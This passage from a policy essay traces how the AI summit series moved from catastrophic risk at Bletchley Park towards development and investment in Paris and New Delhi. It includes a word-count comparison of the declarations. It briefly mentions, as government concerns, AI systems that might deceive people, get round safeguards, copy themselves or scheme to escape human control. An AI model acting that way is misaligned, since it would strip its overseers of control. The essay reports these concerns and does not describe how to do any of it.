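Not everyone who regrets the change wants to reverse it. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "a mistake" to try to steer the New Delhi summit back to the goals of Bletchley Park. He thought that discussing extreme risks in the same meeting as inclusion and social harms would set the people who care about each against one another and weaken any agreement. He preferred separate channels for security risks. Britain and the United States would test frontier models together and bring in allies later, while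 countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, would help the two sides understand each other.

### Correction

Critics of the first agenda object to different things about it, and their objections lead to different remedies.

Some critics object to who took part. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the AI safety field "has not done a good job" of including the Global South and called this a flaw. Rachel Adams said that mainstream discussion of safety had not made enough room for the region's "expertise" and "realities". Britain did invite developing countries to Bletchley Park, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, but British officials had settled the subject before they arrived.

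Adams, Iliadis and the speakers at one New Delhi session wanted more countries to have a say in AI safety. Neither Adams nor Iliadis said it was the wrong subject. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes the session's discussion of how developing economies could influence safety and technical standards by acting together. In this version of the correction, a summit could include more countries and keep its original topic.

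The French and Indian organisers wanted a bigger change. Seven months before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that "safety" tended to make people focus on risks and kept them from being "on the front foot". She did not want a conversation only "for the happy few". She said people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia needed access to computing power and data, and practical training in how to use them. She doubted that talk of frontier models or red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) meant much to ordinary citizens. She would rather tell them how AI could help detect cancer or improve education.

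Bouverot also criticised the method of the early summits. She praised them for bringing people together, but said that governments had to "stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments". She wanted technical standards, and published results showing how well companies met them. The critics of Paris saw the Seoul promises as the best thing the series had produced, whereas she thought there had been enough promises of that kind. She still said that the summit should review what companies had already agreed to, which is the follow-up that Campos and Touzet found missing from the programme.

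French officials had another reason to distrust talk of extreme risk. Bouverot had co-chaired a government commission on AI whose report, according to the Carnegie Endowment, largely dismissed the risks as hype and suggested that talk of them was helping to justify barriers to new competitors. The companies that stood to gain were mostly American. Safety rules with high fixed costs favour large companies, and France had reason to worry about this because its leading AI developer, Mistral, was a start-up. The argument holds even if the risks are real, because a rule can both reduce a danger and keep out competitors, so it is not evidence that the danger is small.

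Not every French official was so dismissive. Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, said in 2024 that governments should prepare for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but also for everyday problems such as bias, cybersecurity and changes to work. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, reported his remarks and welcomed the wider agenda. It added that many speakers at a London event were glad that the Seoul summit's title had dropped "safety", because this let people discuss specific, known harms.

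India's organisers made an economic argument. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the information technology ministry, explained it in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). He said India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" and towards what AI could do for human development. His interviewer cited a survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 19% of Indians, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Krishnan gave two reasons for the difference. Earlier waves of automation replaced manual labour, while AI threatens office work, which accounts for a smaller share of jobs in India than in rich countries. Indians also see AI as a chance to "leapfrog" and speed up their country's development.

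He had been blunter in a September 2025 speech, in which, according to the Atlantic Council, he said AI was "probably the last opportunity" for the countries of the Global South to truly grow. Anyone who believes this will see caution as harmful, because it delays growth that poor countries need most. But Krishnan's comparison between India and the rich countries was about jobs. It does not apply to an engineered disease or a large cyberattack, which could do as much damage in a country with few office workers as in one with many.

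Abhishek Singh's remark that "the worst has not come true" fits the same outlook. He acknowledged the danger in the same interview, saying that the organisers knew "the risks are there" and citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence. He seems to have been arguing about priorities. Transformer criticised the timing of the remark, because Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

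Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) state the Indian case most directly in their introduction to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of Carnegie India essays. They call development and getting AI to people it has not yet reached legitimate aims for international cooperation on AI, "not secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety". Nidhi Singh also thought the New Delhi declaration proved that a developing country could set terms that others would accept. More than 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, an American research institute, thought instead that so many governments signed because the text set a low bar.

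Some commentators had no particular interest in development but were tired of hearing about existential risk. One was Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, had complained that Paris "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), MacCarthy welcomed the change and called speculative risks a distraction from real ones. But his list of real risks includes AI that helps amateurs make biological or chemical weapons or makes cyberattacks much more powerful, and he wanted government institutes to go on testing models for these dangers. Misuse of this kind was one of the two categories of risk on the British agenda in 2023. MacCarthy wanted to drop only the other category, loss of control.

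Jovan Kurbalija, who writes about digital diplomacy, called Paris "a triumph of clarity and purpose" in a blog post that eTrade for all republished. He was pleased that governments had turned from long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the move away from existential threats a "welcome shift" and approved of the attention to human rights and the future of work. But they considered the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies could not agree on a shared approach to regulation.

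One can share these aims and still doubt that the later summits served them. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of AI's current harms was also "notably muted" in Paris. David Leslie, a researcher on AI ethics, told Euronews (2025) that the summit had not gone far enough on global inequities. He wanted more discussion of access to computing power and of fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries. Stanford HAI, a research institute on AI, called the event "a showcase of national technological ambitions". The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, was sceptical of India's promise to give the Global South a voice, and linked that promise to the country's pursuit of "economic and diplomatic leadership".

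These complaints seriously weaken the claim that Paris was a correction. If the summit spent less time on catastrophic risk without spending more on present harms, most of the freed time went to investment and national promotion.

The claim holds up better for New Delhi. Nidhi Singh argued that the formal working groups gave subjects such as retraining and linguistic inclusion institutional weight they had lacked at earlier summits. By her count, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter on access to AI resources. The charter is voluntary, but it gives officials a text to build on. The companies that control the most capable models and much of the world's computing power also send their chief executives to the AI summits, so a government that wants something from those companies has good reason to raise it there. That is one answer to Britain's argument in 2023 that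 other forums could handle the wider subjects.

### Endurance

Cuéllar would not choose between dilution and correction because he thought a discussion of risk needed willing participants. Countries see a technology's benefits and drawbacks differently depending on how rich they are. He gave the example of fossil fuels, which brought cheap fertiliser and transport to people who had lacked both but offered less to people who were already comfortable. Unless a summit takes such differences seriously, he told Nidhi Singh, "you cannot really have a global conversation about risks and governance". He thought the crowds in New Delhi, who wanted to know what AI meant for their jobs and families, helped make that conversation possible.

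Others go further and care less about what any one summit discusses than about whether there will be another. An expert on international governance, quoted anonymously by Transformer, said that "the key thing for me is that the summit series carries on". If "something bad" happened in about 2029 and everyone agreed that governments had to meet, the expert said, they would be "very grateful to have a summit series".

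Velasco and colleagues favoured leaving hosts so much freedom because they thought strict rules could put some governments off, and that keeping governments committed would matter more than any choice of institutional design. On this view, Macron's investment announcements and India's exhibition halls were part of what it took to keep the series going. Velasco and colleagues were unsure, though, how much the loose format had helped so far.

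A regular date can also be useful when the host has little interest in the original subject. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, complained that the organisers had completely ignored Bengio's report, but he applauded Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for making new safety commitments in the run-up to the summit. The deadline from Seoul seems to have had some effect, even though the French organisers did little with the results. Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes companies and researchers, told Axios she was confident that people in Paris were having useful conversations about safety "because the right people are here", whatever the official documents contained.

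Critics call the summits photo opportunities. Cuéllar did not entirely disagree, but said he "would rather live in a world where these summits are happening". To support this, he gave three historical examples of progress that had taken many unpromising meetings: the end of smallpox, the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000, and the protection of the ozone layer.

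These examples support his argument less than he suggests. The World Health Organization ran the campaign against smallpox, and binding treaties brought about much of the progress on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The people involved also kept working on the same problem for years. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol for that reason, as evidence that a clear scope helps.

A more serious difficulty is that a series that survives by changing its subject may be of little use in the crisis its defenders have in mind. Governments would need officials who understand frontier systems, know their counterparts abroad and are used to sharing sensitive information with them. A summit run like a trade fair would not prepare such officials, and the next one might be ten months away. The argument is also hard to test, because the main benefit it claims would come only in a crisis that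 has not happened, and because it counts even a summit that achieves nothing as a success if another follows. Transformer called gratitude for the forum's existence "a depressingly low bar".

Supporters of endurance can reply that changing the subject of an existing summit is easier than starting a new one. The history of the series only partly supports this. Britain announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later, so a determined government can set one up quickly. Assembling the same countries would probably be harder today. Singh and colleagues note that all the G7 countries, China and Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and few meetings on AI bring those governments together. Ó hÉigeartaigh, though no admirer of the Paris summit, also expected that a major security incident could make agreement possible sooner than people think. The reply is strongest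 if the officials who work on frontier risks keep meeting in the meantime.

Cuéllar defends the broader summits, but he seems to want something like that himself. He told Nidhi Singh that he hoped the Geneva summit would help countries share ways of testing whether AI models scheme or could escape human control, so he would still like the original subject to have a place at the summits.

### The questions that divide them

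This disagreement is partly about values. No document can settle how a poor country should weigh a possible catastrophe against growth it needs now. But the three readings also depend on claims about what happened, and there is evidence about those.

If governments reduced catastrophic risk from the declarations' main subject to a passing mention, that is plain evidence of dilution. Supporters of the correction reading need to show commitments on access and work that go beyond the good wishes in the earlier texts. Counting words is not enough to judge either reading. Carnegie India author Tejas Bharadwaj points out that "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration, but governments can drop a word and keep discussing its subject under another name.

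It is unclear whether the hosts caused the change. Many critics blame Macron or the Indian organisers, and the argument for endurance assumes that hosts value their freedom because they can use it. But Transformer agreed with Abhishek Singh that the wider debate had already moved away from catastrophic risk, and in his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. If almost any government would have chosen a similar agenda in 2025, the rules for hosts explain much less of the change.

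How much was lost in keeping the series going depends on whether work on catastrophic risk suffered. Safety institutes may have kept testing models, and companies may have kept their promises, while leaders talked about data centres. In that case, the subject lost little besides prestige. If the work slowed, or companies let their promises lapse because nobody asked about them, the loss was much greater.

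Different rules might have kept the agenda steadier. Velasco and colleagues propose a permanent track for frontier AI, with a broader one for each host to shape. People who fear dilution will see this as an obvious fix. Those who think the first agenda was a mistake may object that the permanent track would keep the priorities of a few rich countries ahead of everyone else's. Anyone who cares most about endurance has to ask whether a leader would still volunteer to host a summit whose main subject other governments had already chosen.

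## What the four summit declarations say about risk

Governments described catastrophic risk in some detail in the texts they endorsed at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but wrote almost nothing about it at Paris and New Delhi. The word "risk" appears once in the Paris statement, in a sentence about false information, and nowhere in the New Delhi declaration.

The four summits produced five main texts, because leaders and ministers in Seoul endorsed separate ones. The counts below come from official copies. The UK government published the copies of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the copy of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris and New Delhi texts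 come from the websites of the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs, respectively.

The counts leave out headings and closing lists of countries. They include plurals and hyphenated forms such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe", "inclusivity" or "developing". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words, and the lengths are approximate.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
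|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 1,770 | 795 | 890 |
| "Risk" | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.8) | 20 (11.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| "Innovation" | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 7 (4.0) | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.4) |
| "Inclusive" | 6 (5.3) | 2 (2.9) | 3 (1.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "Development" | 5 (4.4) | 7 (10.3) | 18 (10.2) | 8 (10.1) | 11 (12.4) |
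| Catastrophic or severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | None | None |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | None | Systems that "evade human oversight" | None | None |
| Promise with a date | To meet again in 2024 | None | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

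The large drop in the rate for "risk" came in Paris, although in the leaders' texts alone the decline appears to begin in Seoul. The rate in the Seoul leaders' text was almost two-thirds lower than Bletchley Park's, but the rate in the statement that ministers endorsed the next day was much closer to Bletchley Park's.

### Severe harm from frontier systems

The Bletchley Declaration says the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It says this harm could come from people misusing a system or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

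The leaders in Seoul did not mention severe harm, though they did mention the responsibility of frontier developers and the companies' new safety commitments. Their ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which sounds milder, but they described the danger more specifically. The Seoul Ministerial Statement covers systems that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. The wider agenda in Seoul therefore did not necessarily weaken the language on risk.

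The ministers also planned to identify risk thresholds for frontier systems. In the press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The statement itself is more cautious, because ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit and did not promise to agree on any.

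The Paris statement contains nothing about those thresholds, misuse or loss of control. Governments praised the first two summits for their work on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", as if safety were a past concern. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". The word "safety" appears four times, including once in the title of the Bletchley Park summit, so CSIS exaggerated slightly when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

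In New Delhi, governments came closest to discussing risk in half a sentence, where they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is very similar to a passage in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". The Indian drafters may have adapted the earlier sentence, or both may have used a stock diplomatic phrase. The New Delhi text has "security aspects" in place of "risks" and "remains important" in place of "especially urgent". It isn't clear what the governments meant by "security aspects". They could have been referring to AI-assisted cyberattacks, or only to protecting AI systems from hackers.

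Anda Bologa correctly claims in a piece for CEPA that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". Neither word appears in the headings either, and "safe" is also absent. The working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Bologa's quotation is slightly inaccurate, however. She writes that the "security aspects" remain important, whereas the governments said only that understanding them remains important.

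### Everyday harms and access

At Bletchley Park, governments mentioned bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content. The New Delhi declaration mentions none of these. The only drawback of AI that governments clearly acknowledged in it was the technology's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. An AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), described a cautious tone on risks such as misinformation and surveillance, but neither word is in the declaration. The text therefore does not support the claim, made by defenders of the later summits, that hosts turned from speculative dangers to real ones.

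The New Delhi declaration gives far more space to AI access than the 2023 declaration did, as the correction reading would predict. But it commits governments to little. They "take note" of seven items, including the charter on access to AI resources, and in diplomatic texts that phrase usually means acknowledging something without endorsing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the other four texts combined, though none of the five is legally binding. The ministers in Seoul had gone further on some of the same subjects, writing that they were "committed" to promoting AI education and to making AI resources easier for small companies and researchers to obtain.

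The New Delhi declaration also does not mention the earlier summits, the next one or the United Nations. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that ministers and experts would meet for that dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, only five months after the New Delhi summit.

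### What word counts miss

Some of these words have too many meanings for a count to be very informative. "Development" has its highest rate in New Delhi, but this is weak evidence of more concern for poor countries. Only one of its 11 uses there, "economic and social development", plainly refers to their development. The others are about research and development, training workers, or building AI systems and platforms. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the Seoul ministers' statement is in "social safety nets".

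Much of the New Delhi declaration is about access for people and countries that have little, although the word "inclusive" does not appear in it. Governments could similarly have described dangerous capabilities without using the word "safety", but the declaration does not describe them.

A declaration is also a compromise. According to Worldcrunch, diplomats and experts usually negotiate the text of an international conference for weeks and leave only the disputed passages, in brackets, for leaders to settle. The final text is what every endorser could accept. A government may have lost the argument over a subject it cares a great deal about, or endorsed a sentence it never intended to act on.

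Governments and companies also do important work outside the declarations. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention Britain's new AI safety institute or the scientific report that Bengio would chair, though both lasted long after the summit. In Seoul, the companies made their safety promises in a separate document, and the leaders put a statement on safety science in an annex to their declaration. The British government signed other agreements in Paris, including one on cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The counts therefore measure what governments were willing to say together, but are a poor measure of how much safety work they were doing.

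### China in Seoul, and the two refusals in Paris

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts. CSIS reported that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which explains its absence from the leaders' declaration. According to the UK government, Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting in person and took part in the discussions on safety. The Independent reported that China did not sign the ministers' statement, but gave no reason. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley six months earlier, so a reference to severe harm was probably not the reason.

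China endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The US government declined to explain why, the Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that policies for growth should come before safety.

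The British government gave different reasons for its refusal. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, thought the refusal could be a sign that Britain was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley Park. The Paris statement gives their view some support, since it contains nothing about the misuse of frontier systems.

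Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the declaration. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

The weak language on risk was written before Vance's speech, so the speech did not cause it. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated three days before the summit opened on 10 February, was almost identical to the final version, and its paragraph on safety was the same word for word. The main change was in a sentence on governance, where a vaguer reference to taking note of discussions elsewhere replaced one to mapping existing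 work. A footnote limited the draft to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. This left little room for military questions, though governments could still have written about criminals or terrorists misusing AI.

### Whether India traded content for signatures

The Indian government clearly wanted a long list of endorsers. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, said the declaration already had more than 70 and that he hoped to pass 80. India then delayed publication by a day to collect more. It published the declaration with 88 endorsers and added others later, which may be why CEPA counts 91 countries and the current official list has 90 countries and two organisations.

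That list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia. It also includes 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The exceptions are Türkiye and Nigeria, even though Nigeria co-chaired one of India's working groups.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that such wide support, "especially from the US", showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. But the number of endorsers alone does not predict how strong a text is. Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration, and it contains less about severe harm than the text that 27 countries endorsed the next day. In Paris, governments left severe harm out of the declaration, and the United States still did not endorse it.

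The American position seems to have changed because India's drafters left out of the New Delhi declaration most of what the United States reportedly disliked in the Paris statement. The Paris text uses "sustainable" six times and "inclusive" four times, and refers several times to UN agreements. The New Delhi text has none of these and instead mentions respect for "national sovereignty" and "national laws". The drafters also removed the last uses of "safety", which Vance had wanted to rank below growth.

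The new wording is consistent with a concession made to win signatures, but India may have preferred it anyway, and only the negotiating drafts could settle the matter. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggested that the US endorsement of the declaration might still show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The two positions are compatible because the declaration requires nothing of the governments that endorsed it.

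Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. The New Delhi declaration contains less about global governance than the Paris statement did, and its only mention of national security is the vague half-sentence about "security aspects". Both objections the British government raised in Paris would have justified refusing again.

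## Whether the hosts caused the shift or followed the times

Critics of the Paris summit usually blame Macron for the change of subject, while some admirers of the Trump administration credit JD Vance. On the day of Vance's speech, the R Street Institute, an American free-market group, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which said he had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. Other explanations are competition for AI investment, European worry about falling behind, and fading concern about catastrophic risk. If any of these is right, a different host might have run much the same summit.

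Dates are the best test of whether the hosts caused the shift, because a cause has to come before its effect. The French summit is the most useful case, since safety became much less prominent there and the organisers left dated plans and drafts.

### What France had settled before the American election

France was chosen as a host before the mood changed, so the change was not the reason for the choice. CSIS dates the plan for a French summit to the Bletchley Park meeting in November 2023, when concern about catastrophic risk was high. The American government then strongly supported the British agenda. Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that she would join Sunak's summit to advance global collaboration on AI (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

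Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), a French association that supports the United Nations. That month, the AI commission she co-chaired published the report that largely dismissed extreme risks as hype. On 21 May, Macron joined the Seoul summit by video from the Élysée Palace. That day he told technology executives and politicians at the palace that Paris would become "the city of artificial intelligence", and announced new investment (Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*).

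The title "AI Action Summit" dates from about the same time. Bouverot explained it partly by saying that the third summit had to show people that governments were "not just meeting to meet", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. Shortly after the Seoul summit, Henri Verdier presented the five tracks at an event in London, and IFOW could already give the exact dates of the Paris meeting. The working groups started in June. More than 800 people eventually took part in them, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*.

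The American election on 5 November came too late to have caused the five tracks, although French officials could have guessed that Donald Trump might win. Their complaints at the time were about President Biden. In July, Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of frontier systems, partly because it resented American dominance. His example was a Biden order that made American computing providers report when foreigners trained powerful models. Bouverot's commission saw the order as a way to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier.

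France therefore moved away from the safety agenda partly in opposition to the American government, months before that government turned against the agenda too. South Korea, co-hosting with Britain, had also widened the programme while Biden was president.

### What changed between November and February

Three weeks after the election, France sent other EU governments a note on its plans. The note, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), lists the same five topics and three possible main results: a platform to help countries build AI capacity, measures to make AI more sustainable, and clearer and more inclusive global governance. None of the three is about the safety of frontier systems. The note includes misinformation, bias and "malicious use" among the risks, but not loss of control.

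Drafts of the closing statement still included safety. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reported on 13 December that a draft included plans for a new forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of AI safety institutes. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reported that in an early draft, possibly the same one, governments also promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from earlier summits.

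Neither item is in the draft of 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full. In that draft, governments now only "note" the voluntary commitments, as they do in the final statement. French negotiators seem to have lost or abandoned both items between mid-December and the end of January, a period that included Trump's inauguration on 20 January. The new administration could have influenced these cuts, but so could other events of that winter, including the sudden success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a huge American plan for AI infrastructure.

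However, the choice of cuts doesn't look like an attempt to please Washington. The January draft kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and mentioned gender equality and several UN agreements. Transformer predicted that the United States might refuse to sign because of this kind of language. French drafters who wanted an American signature would have removed those words first, and a promise to monitor companies would have been only one problem among many.

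Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that negotiators had also scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. A general retreat like this is common when many governments negotiate against a deadline, and it makes a deliberate campaign against safety less likely. The organisers may still have been happy to see safety dropped. Transformer reported that Bouverot had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

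The organisers could have added four other subjects without safety nearly disappearing. In January 2025, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues still described the safety work as "a core component" of the summit, within the track on trust, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They hoped companies would report there on their safety frameworks. The five tracks left room for that, and the organisers decided how to use the main hall.

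### What Vance and Kratsios could have changed

On 11 February, the second day of the summit, Vance told the leaders that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, transcript published by Roll Call). He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and to stay free of ideological bias, warned against excessive regulation, and promised policies that would help workers. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In a less quoted remark near the end, he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

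The five tracks were more than eight months old by then, and the wording on safety had been in the draft since at least 30 January. The day before Vance spoke, Landi (2025) reported in *'Long live AI'* that Macron had also used the summit to urge AI companies to choose France over Britain, the United States or China. One of Vance's main arguments was that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. Bouverot's commission had raised the same suspicion eleven months earlier.

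Vance could still influence what came later. Within hours of his speech, the European Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, a law on compensation for harm caused by AI. That decision almost certainly took more than an afternoon to prepare, so the speech is a poor explanation for it. He probably had more effect on the next summit's declaration, because the Indian government now knew what kind of text the United States would reject. But he did not give India the theme for its summit. Modi spoke before him that morning, and Vance referred to Modi's remarks.

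A year later, Michael Kratsios led the American delegation to New Delhi, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House transcript). He argued that AI governance had to be local, and that attention to "speculative risks" kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered these countries help to buy American technology, including new finance programmes and a Tech Prosperity Corps of technical volunteers.

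Kratsios, who represented the American government, made a smaller claim for Vance than the R Street Institute had. He said Vance had "sought to refocus the AI conversation" in Paris, and he welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact". But he doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic", because many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

His speech came too late to change India's programme, since the working groups had finished meeting in January. A host can also arrange a programme without asking Washington. American preferences had a better chance of affecting the declaration, because it needed other governments' support and a host who wants an American signature has to consider American objections. The programme and the declaration moved in different directions after Paris. India gave safety its own working group, which Transformer described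 as an improvement, but the declaration did not use the word "safety".

### Investment, European worry and fading concern

Competition for investment existed before the Paris summit and influenced every host, including Britain in 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why the subject changed. Sunak tried to attract AI companies by making Britain the home of AI safety, while Macron offered them nuclear power and promised simpler rules.

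The competition did grow more intense. According to Hersey, OpenAI said during the Paris summit that Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it changed its regulations. Any European host would have felt that pressure in early 2025, and most would probably have given investors a prominent place.

European worry about falling behind also began early enough to have affected the French plans. Pouget recalls that before the EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, France "almost sank" it by trying to weaken its limits on powerful systems. By the summit, the worry had spread well beyond France. According to CSIS, Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders in Paris that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". This worry helps explain the tone in Paris, but not why South Korea had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda or why India chose development.

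It is harder to say when concern faded, partly because people lost interest at different times, and many experts did not lose interest at all. Shortly before the Paris summit, Dario Amodei expected human-level AI by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence was three to five years away. The French government had never seemed very worried. Pouget notes that it signed international declarations on grave threats from AI while playing down those threats.

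Political attention appears to have been falling already in Seoul. IFOW noted that companies had sent legal representatives instead of chief executives, and CSIS found lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage than at Bletchley Park. Britain was still a co-host and safety was still a main subject, so French choices cannot explain the drop. But organisers had described Seoul as a "mini summit", and CSIS thought a smaller event was bound to attract less attention.

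### Britain changes a name

Britain is a useful comparison because it faced many of the same pressures in February 2025 but was not hosting a summit. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and helping the economy grow.

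Britain had created the world's first AI safety institute and the first AI safety summit, but now it too was dropping the word "safety" and talking about growth. A host's freedom to choose an agenda played no part in this decision, so the decision is good evidence that the wider political climate had changed.

The institute's work changed much less than its name. It would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

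Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in more detail. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. He also cited Bengio's report on the possibility of risks "from the models themselves", not only from people misusing them. This suggests that he still took catastrophic risk seriously. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

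France and Britain therefore responded to the same political climate that winter in nearly opposite ways. The French organisers kept work, culture and the environment on the agenda and gave little attention to the dangers of frontier systems. The British government kept those dangers on its agenda and told its institute to leave bias to others. The political climate can explain why both talked about growth, but their different choices about risk look like national ones.

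The comparison is imperfect because Britain had an institute with staff, a budget and a reputation to protect, while France had to fill a very large event. Kyle may also have renamed the institute partly to please Washington, since Vance had just complained about ideological bias and censorship. If so, he did it without giving up research on biological weapons or loss of control.

### If Britain had hosted in 2025

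If Britain had held a summit in February 2025, Keir Starmer would have hosted it. His Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government then delayed the legislation, possibly for fear of losing investment from American companies, and Kyle said ministers needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with firms that spent more on innovation than the British state did.

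Meanwhile, the government asked Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley Park, to draw up a plan for Britain to benefit from AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, proposed more investment in infrastructure and wider use of AI, while keeping support for the institute's testing.

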